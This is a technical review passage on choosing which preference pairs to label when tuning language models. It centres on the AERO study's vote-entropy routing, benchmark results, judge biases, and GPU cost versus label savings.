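If a share p of raters prefers response A, a normal approximation gives the number of labels needed to establish, with 95% one-sided confidence, that A is the majority's choice:

n = 1.645² × p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²

| Share preferring A | Reward gap under Bradley-Terry | Labels needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 0.20 | 268 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 65 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 9 |
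| 90% | 2.20 | 2 |

The figure of 2 is too low because the approximation fails with so few labels. An exact test needs at least five, all for A. The other figures are also too low, since 65 labels on a 60–40 pair give only about an even chance of showing that A is preferred. An 80% chance takes about 150 labels.

If a reward model always picks the response with the higher score, one label is enough for each pair. In experiments like those with SEA and AERO, a near-tie therefore needs no more labels than an obvious case, which may make rules that select close pairs look more effective than they are.

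Close pairs are still the most informative by the p(1 − p) measure used earlier. After 16 labels, the estimated reward gap has a standard error of about 0.5 for a 60–40 pair and 0.8 for a 90–10 pair. But the 60–40 pair's true gap is only 0.41, so its winner is still in doubt, while the 90–10 pair's gap of 2.2 is large enough to make the winner clear.

This matters most for rules that keep labelling until the winner is clear. Zhao and Jun prove that the number of labels a pair needs grows as one over the square of its gap. In their example, one of d unrelated comparisons has a small gap ε and the rest have a gap of 1. An APO-style rule spreads labels almost evenly and needs on the order of d/ε², while Zhao and Jun's rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 comparisons and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

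That is a large saving if the aim is to get every comparison right. But half of the 200 labels go to one near-tie, where picking the wrong response loses only a tenth as much reward as it would elsewhere. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should rank all the responses, not just find the best one. A label on a close pair can also improve predictions for other pairs that share its features.

A simpler rule, which always labels the pair with the smallest estimated gap, can get stuck on nearly tied pairs. Zhao and Jun simulated 100 pairs, of which 40 were nearly tied and differed from the rest along one shared direction. The rule mostly chose those 40 and collected few labels in other directions. Even after 20,000 labels, its estimates for many of the easy pairs were still uncertain.

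Ensemble rules should respond differently to noise. Infomax selects pairs on which the heads' predictions differ. If a pair's labels split 60–40, that difference should shrink as labels accumulate, so the rule eventually selects other pairs. Double Thompson sampling may keep selecting the same two nearly equal top responses, because a small difference between heads is enough to change which one ranks first.

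### Filters for ambiguous pairs

One way to deal with noise is to avoid ambiguous pairs. *AERO* drops pairs when its heads typically predict a win probability between 29% and 71%, which helped slightly in a test where the labeller was never ambiguous. BAL-PM does this less strictly, by subtracting average entropy. People can also filter pairs. The team described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found many extremely ambiguous pairs in its data, started with the objective and less controversial pairs, and discarded any that an annotator could not decide. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) ranked prompts to reduce ties when raters compared two models, but its aim was to evaluate the models, not to train them.

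Filtering has a drawback when the labels come from people. If people split 71–29 on every pair, two raters would agree 59% of the time. Raters agree less often than that on the persuasive arguments in the table, so a filter with *AERO*'s threshold could discard much of such a dataset. A filter based on reward heads can also fail to distinguish a pair that divides people from one the heads haven't learned about yet, because the heads may predict about one half for both.

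Some pairs that divide raters are worth keeping. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people want an answer that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. Even if raters split 50–50, each might choose the same answer every time, and a model could learn which answer suits which user. Simulators that draw each label independently leave out these consistent individual preferences.

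Raters differ in reliability, so choosing the rater as well as the pair could help. The 2026 statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes methods that do both. Distinguishing unreliable raters from people with different tastes requires repeated labels on the same prompts. Community Alignment has at least ten raters on each of 2,582 prompts, which is usually enough to identify the favourite when preferences split 90–10 but far too few when they split 60–40.

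## Labels, GPU hours and benchmarks in one head-to-head test

Exploration uses extra computation to save labels, so a fair comparison must count both. *AERO*, published in November 2026 by Shrey Singhal, Nannan Huang and Haytham Fayek of RMIT University, reports both totals. It compares four online methods on the same UltraFeedback prompts: passive online DPO; SEA, which picks pairs by ensemble disagreement; COPO, which adds a count-based bonus to the DPO loss; and the paper's own method, also called AERO. The researchers tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The Skywork reward model from the SEA experiments supplied the labels.

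### Choosing which prompts need a label

SEA sends a random 70% of its pairs to the labeller. AERO chooses them by prompt. In each round the policy writes 20 responses to each of 128 prompts, and each of 20 reward heads votes for the response it scores highest. AERO then measures how split the vote is:

vote entropy = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of heads that voted for a given response, and the sum is over all responses. A unanimous vote gives 0, a 15–5 split gives 0.56, and an even split between two responses gives 0.69.

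Prompts with high vote entropy go to the labeller. The cut-off comes from Otsu's method, a 1979 technique for separating dark pixels from light ones. It tries every way of splitting the batch into a low group and a high group, and keeps the split with the largest value of

(share in low group) × (share in high group) × (difference between group averages)²

Suppose six prompts have vote entropies of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.2. Splitting them three and three gives the highest between-group variance, 0.22, compared with 0.13 or 0.15 if the boundary moves one place either way, so the last three go to the labeller. Because the cut-off adapts to each batch, the share of prompts above it ranged from 19% to 66%.

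For those prompts, AERO selects the pair as SEA does. For the rest, it picks the pair on which the ensemble's average prediction is most confident and uses that average as the label. Only the policy trains on these synthetic labels. AERO also filters out pairs for which the individual heads predict values near 0.5. In the earlier sentiment example, it would drop the two "positive" answers, where every head predicts 0.5, and keep "positive" against "Neutral", where the heads are confident but disagree. The filter removed about 5.5% of the training pairs. During the first eight rounds, the heads have had too little training to make useful predictions, so AERO sends every prompt to the labeller.

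The synthetic labels were often wrong. In a 100-round audit, Singhal and colleagues had the labeller judge 6,381 pairs that the ensemble had labelled, and the two agreed on 76.4%. These were the ensemble's most confident pairs on the prompts where its heads agreed most. The heads share one frozen transformer, so they can all make the same mistake. If the audit's agreement rate held throughout the 1B runs, about 13% of the pairs used to train the policy had the wrong label.

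### The random-routing control

AERO could beat SEA only because it requests fewer labels and trains on more synthetic ones. To test this, Singhal and colleagues replaced the vote with a random choice that sent the same average share of prompts to the labeller, and changed nothing else. They ran both versions on the 1B model with three seeds. AERO had the higher average win rate at every number of labels that both versions reached. It also led overall in all three pairs of runs, which would happen one time in eight if the vote made no difference.

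The control routes prompts at random, so the labeller sees fewer disputed prompts and the ensemble labels more of them, probably with more errors than on other prompts. Either change could explain AERO's lead, so the result supports the routing rule as a whole but doesn't show that the collected labels were more informative.

The exact share of prompts sent to the labeller mattered surprisingly little. Singhal and colleagues also tried fixed shares, with one seed each, always choosing the prompts with the highest vote entropy:

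| Share sent to the labeller | Labels after 500 rounds | Win rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 10,400 | 66.19 |
| 25% | 16,700 | 65.58 |
| About 46% (AERO, three seeds) | 26,900–27,600 | 63.75–64.61 |
| 65% | 39,800 | 66.80 |

Almost four times as many labels raised the win rate by 0.6 points, which is within the variation between runs. AERO therefore probably collects more labels than it needs with its automatic cut-off. The flat results also make it hard to estimate how much each label helps in this setup. If 10,400 labels are enough, most of the later improvement comes from training the policy on what the reward heads have already learned.

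### Two benchmarks at 8 billion parameters

The labeller also scored those win rates, so the outside benchmarks are a better test. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 general prompts, on which GPT-4 Turbo judged each policy's answers against those of another GPT-4 Turbo model. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult, often technical prompts from Chatbot Arena, on which GPT-4.1 judged the answers against those of an early version of GPT-4. The table shows the 8B results, with the adjustments for length and style described below.

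| Method | Labels | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard, style-controlled (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference tuning | 0 | 29.71 | 17.0 (15.8–18.7) |
| Passive online DPO | 38,400 | 40.47 | 17.7 (16.5–19.0) |
| COPO | 38,400 | 38.85 | 15.1 (13.6–16.3) |
| SEA | 27,300 | 44.36 | 15.8 (14.3–17.1) |
| AERO | 18,300 | 44.39 | 17.2 (15.8–19.0) |

On AlpacaEval, SEA and AERO scored almost four points higher than passive online DPO, with 29% and 52% fewer labels respectively. On Arena-Hard, every method's interval overlaps that of the untuned model, and SEA and COPO scored lower than the untuned model.

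Singhal and colleagues ran each method only once at 8B. AERO's AlpacaEval score rose by 0.3 points between 6,600 and 12,500 labels, then by 3.5 points between 12,500 and 18,300. These uneven gains suggest a good deal of noise. The choice of prompts alone gives each score a standard error of up to about 1.7 points.

Some of the results on the smaller models were replicated. With three seeds on the 1.5B model, AERO averaged 15.32 on AlpacaEval, SEA 14.23 and COPO 12.50, with standard errors of 0.2 to 0.4. On the 1B model the averages were 11.71, 11.54 and 11.09, too close to show which method is best. The AlpacaEval scores for passive online DPO, 12.85 on the 1.5B model and 8.81 on the 1B model, come from single runs, so even here the gap between exploratory and passive collection has no error bar.

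### Length control and style control

AI judges tend to favour long answers. Length control fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices, with terms for the model's quality, the prompt's difficulty and the difference in length. It then computes the win rate the model would have if the answers were equally long. Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons, which is 0.41 in log-odds (the log of wins divided by losses), and the regression attributes 0.30 of that to longer answers. The remaining 0.11 corresponds to a length-controlled win rate of 53%.

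At 8B this adjustment raised the scores of the tuned policies, because their answers were 12% to 16% shorter than the untuned model's. Without it, passive online DPO gained 4.4 points over the untuned model and SEA gained 7.7. With it, they gained 10.8 and 14.7, so about half of the reported improvement comes from adjusting for shorter answers. The adjustment had less effect on the exploratory methods' lead over passive online DPO. SEA's lead rose from 3.2 points to 3.9, and AERO's from 2.8 to 3.9.

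Style control on Arena-Hard works in a similar way but also removes the effect of Markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text. AERO's raw score was 19.0, against 18.0 for the untuned model. With style control, that lead fell to 0.2 points.

Scores adjusted in this way are not comparable across studies. *RLBFF* (2025) reran the recommended Arena-Hard scoring script on existing answers and got 50.1 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, compared with 58.0 on the official leaderboard.

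### How well the evaluators agree

Singhal and colleagues use AlpacaEval as their main outside benchmark. They cite a 2024 finding that its length-controlled scores had a rank correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes. A rank correlation of 1 means two lists have the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

Later evidence is less favourable to AlpacaEval. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, repeated the check on 23 models and found a correlation of 0.746 for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 0.882 for style-controlled Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval put Gemma-2-27B slightly above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Chatbot Arena ranked them 58th and 18th. On this evidence, Arena-Hard, which shows no gain from exploration, is the better guide to human preferences.

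However, Liu, Liu and Cohan used Arena-Hard with its original judge, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI has since retired. The replacement judge, GPT-4.1, appears to favor OpenAI models, since *RLBFF* reports that the seven models GPT-4.1 rated highest all came from OpenAI. The reference answers in the AERO study also came from an OpenAI model, so this bias could have lowered the scores of all five Llama policies and hidden differences between them. *LSC-DPO* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to rescore eight public Llama-3-8B policies that had been tuned on fixed preference data. All eight scored below the supervised fine-tuned model they started from (16.3 for DPO, against 26.4 for the starting model), although preference tuning had raised their scores on AlpacaEval. Arena-Hard's flat results at 8B may therefore reflect how this judge scores preference-tuned models in general.

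Singhal and colleagues also checked whether the Skywork labeller and AlpacaEval rank the four methods alike. They compared the rankings at three points in training for each model, and the nine correlations ranged from 0.4 to 1.0. With only four methods, a correlation of 0.8 means that one neighbouring pair is swapped, and a random ordering would reach 0.8 or higher one time in six. All nine correlations are positive, which is some reassurance that the methods learned more than the labeller's quirks. For the 8B scores in the table, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard across the four methods is 0.4.

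### Baselines that could change the ranking

The study has no rejection-sampling baseline. AERO and SEA chose from 20 responses per prompt, COPO from three, and passive online DPO had only two. The reward heads already score all 20 responses, so a baseline that trained on the pair with the highest and lowest average scores would have been easy to add.

AERO already does something very close to this. On prompts where the heads agree, it picks the pair on which their average prediction is most confident, which will usually be the best response against the worst. These pairs made up about 55% of its training data at 1B. The random-routing control also includes them, so comparing AERO with that control does not separate their contribution from the benefit of seeking disagreement.

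The COPO result is also weak evidence against COPO, because the test changed the method. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) introduced it with a few large rounds of training on Zephyr and Llama-3 models, comparing each new response with two from an existing dataset. Singhal and colleagues used only fresh responses and one label per pair. They also trained the counting network once, on 5,000 responses from the initial policy, and then froze it, because a version that kept learning did slightly worse. Freezing the network removed the bonus's main advantage over a fixed bonus, which was that it shrank as the policy repeated itself.

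All four methods used β = 0.1 in the DPO loss, and Singhal and colleagues do not report searching for a better value. In the *LSC-DPO* experiments, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered offline DPO's AlpacaEval score on Llama-3-8B from 19.2 to 8.7. That 10.5-point drop is more than twice the lead of SEA and AERO over passive online DPO, though online training may be less sensitive to β.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, May 2026), a separate retest, reports a similar lead for exploration. It compares three rounds of iterative DPO with and without a bonus, starting from a supervised fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. Its own method, DEPO, combines an optimistic bonus with an uncertainty score like APO's, which is larger for pairs unlike those already labelled. On AlpacaEval, plain DPO scored 36.14, XPO 38.23, a later bonus method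 called POPO 40.13, and DEPO 41.56, each with a reported error of about 0.6 or 0.7. On MT-Bench, where a judge scores multi-turn conversations, the differences among the four methods were within the error.

DEPO's lead over plain DPO depends on the weight of its bonus. On AlpacaEval prompts scored by the training labeller, DEPO won 92.8% of comparisons and plain DPO won 91.2%. DEPO's win rate fell to 90.2% when Zhang, Tang and colleagues cut the weight to a tenth, and to 89.6% when they doubled it.

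The DEPO code experiment avoids the problem of biased judges by running the programs that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote and labelling the one that passed more tests as the winner. On held-out problems, DEPO raised the share solved at the first attempt from 57.6% with plain DPO to 62.5% on easy problems, from 14.5% to 18.8% on medium ones, and from 8.7% to 9.7% on hard ones. These scores measure correctness, so they are better evidence of a real gain than a few points on AlpacaEval. The gain in percentage points was smallest on the hard problems, where good answers are rare and exploration should in theory help most.

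### GPU-hours per label saved

Singhal and colleagues give total resource use for the 1B model, added up over three seeds:

| Method | Responses generated | Labels | GPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passive online DPO | 384,000 | 192,000 | about 67 |
| COPO | 576,000 | 192,000 | about 100 |
| SEA | 3,840,000 | 135,900 | about 170 |
| AERO | 3,840,000 | 81,800 | about 160 |

Most of the extra computation goes into writing 20 responses per prompt instead of two. Dividing the extra GPU-hours by the labels saved, both relative to passive online DPO, gives the computing cost of each saved label:

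SEA: (170 − 67) / (192,000 − 135,900) = 0.0018 GPU-hours

AERO: (160 − 67) / (192,000 − 81,800) = 0.0008 GPU-hours

AERO therefore uses less than half as much extra computation per saved label as SEA. COPO used more computation than passive online DPO and saved no labels. AERO's runs took about 2.4 times as long as the passive ones, a much smaller slowdown than the twentyfold one that Oh and colleagues measured for APL.

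These figures compare whole runs, which ended at different levels of quality. The exploratory policies finished with higher win rates, so they could have matched passive online DPO with fewer labels and less computation than their full runs used. The passive 1B run, however, scored 10.16 on AlpacaEval after 38,400 labels and 8.81 after 64,000, so stopping it early would have saved labels and computation and given a higher score.

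Singhal and colleagues also plot win rate against GPU-hours. Passive online DPO led until about 12 GPU-hours per seed, and AERO led after that. But the passive runs ended at about 22 GPU-hours, while AERO's ran to about 53. Nobody tested passive online DPO with AERO's computing budget, either by training longer or by choosing from more responses.

Methods that change only the loss can avoid most of the extra generation. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) looks for a policy that no other policy would beat in head-to-head comparisons, rather than one that maximises a reward. Its exploratory version uses about as much compute per round as the standard one, and it outperformed the baselines on Llama-3-8B-Instruct when given the same amount of compute.

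### The break-even price of a label

Exploration saves money when a label costs more than the break-even price, which is the GPU-hours per saved label times the price of a GPU-hour. The 1B experiments ran on A100 GPUs with 40 GB of memory. *Cheapest A100 rental per hour* (gpu-cost.pages.dev, 2026) lists these at $0.58 to $3.67 an hour in June 2026. For the wider group of GPUs that includes the A100, Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median of $1.60 for November 2026.

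| Price of a GPU-hour | Break-even label price, SEA | Break-even label price, AERO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.58 | 0.11 cents | 0.05 cents |
| $1.60 | 0.29 cents | 0.14 cents |
| $3.67 | 0.67 cents | 0.31 cents |

Human labels cost far more than this. Digital Divide Data, which sells labelling services, puts general comparisons at well under a dollar to several dollars each, and expert ones higher. At $1 a label, AERO's three runs would have saved about $110,000 for about $150 of extra GPU time. Even at 10 cents, they would have saved $11,000. Melo and colleagues estimated that their method's label savings could be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars at the current scale of language models, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the cost of collecting good preference data at hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions. If people supply the labels, extra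 computation for a small policy is not a serious objection to exploration. Waiting for raters may be a bigger problem, since AERO needs a new batch of labels about every three minutes.

With AI judges, the savings on labels are much closer to the GPU costs. Liu, Liu and Cohan estimated that GPT-4o could judge 500 pairs of responses, each in both orders, for $2, or 0.2 cents per judgement. AlpacaEval's default GPT-4 judge cost about $10 for the benchmark's 805 prompts, or 1.2 cents each. At 0.2 cents per label and $1.60 per GPU-hour, AERO would save a net $70 or so over its three runs, while SEA would lose about $50. At 1.2 cents per label, both would save money.

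A reward model running on the developer's own hardware is cheaper still. If it takes a tenth of a second of GPU time to score a pair, a label costs about 0.004 cents, one-thirtieth of AERO's break-even price. The labeller in this study was such a reward model, so collecting more labels would have been cheaper than exploring. The saving in labels matters only if it carries over to more expensive labellers.

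### Model size

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested exploration while tuning a policy larger than the nine-billion-parameter one used by Asghari and colleagues. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy, but only on a fixed dataset, where the method's extra term makes the policy more cautious. It tested the exploratory version only on summarising Reddit posts. BAL-PM used frozen models of up to 140 billion parameters to train reward models, but did not tune a policy. Oh and colleagues leave open whether their negative result for active selection would hold at 70 billion parameters or more.

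The AERO experiments cover models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. How the lead changes with model size depends on whether one measures it in points or in log-odds, the scale for differences in reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. The table gives the final AlpacaEval scores and the lead on both scales.

| Policy | Passive online DPO | AERO | Lead in points | Lead in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
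| 1B | 8.81 | 11.71 | 2.9 | 0.32 |
| 1.5B | 12.85 | 15.32 | 2.5 | 0.20 |
| 8B | 40.47 | 44.39 | 3.9 | 0.16 |

AERO's lead is largest for the largest policy when measured in percentage points, but in log-odds it halves between 1B and 8B, because moving from 9% to 12% takes a bigger change in reward than moving from 40% to 44%. That decline depends on which checkpoint is used for the passive 1B run. If the run had stopped at its earlier checkpoint, which scored 10.16, AERO's lead would have been 0.16 in log-odds, the same as at 8B.

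The three policies differ in more than size. They come from two model families, Llama and Qwen, and Singhal and colleagues trained the 8B policy with LoRA, a learning rate 40 times higher and 300 rounds instead of 500. The original SEA tests give a cleaner comparison of size because all three of their policies came from the Pythia family. In those tests, SEA's lead held up to 6.9 billion parameters while the gains from APL and XPO faded. The two studies suggest that choosing pairs with an ensemble still helps at around 8 billion parameters, but they don't establish whether the benefit grows or shrinks in larger models.

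Ensembles may also have trouble with larger policies. The reward heads in SEA and AERO sit on a small frozen transformer with about 400 million parameters, which may not be able to distinguish between two answers from a much stronger policy. Asghari and colleagues avoided this by training a reward model as large as the policy, which takes more compute.

The break-even price also rises with model size, because a larger policy needs more GPU time to write 20 responses. As a rough guide, if the extra GPU time grows in proportion to the number of parameters and a GPU-hour still costs $1.60, AERO's break-even price would be about 0.9 cents per label at 8 billion parameters, which is already more than a label from the cheaper AI judge costs. At 70 billion it would be about 8 cents, still well below the price of most human labels. For a dense model with a trillion parameters it would be about $1.10,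 and exploration would no longer clearly save money even with ordinary human labels.
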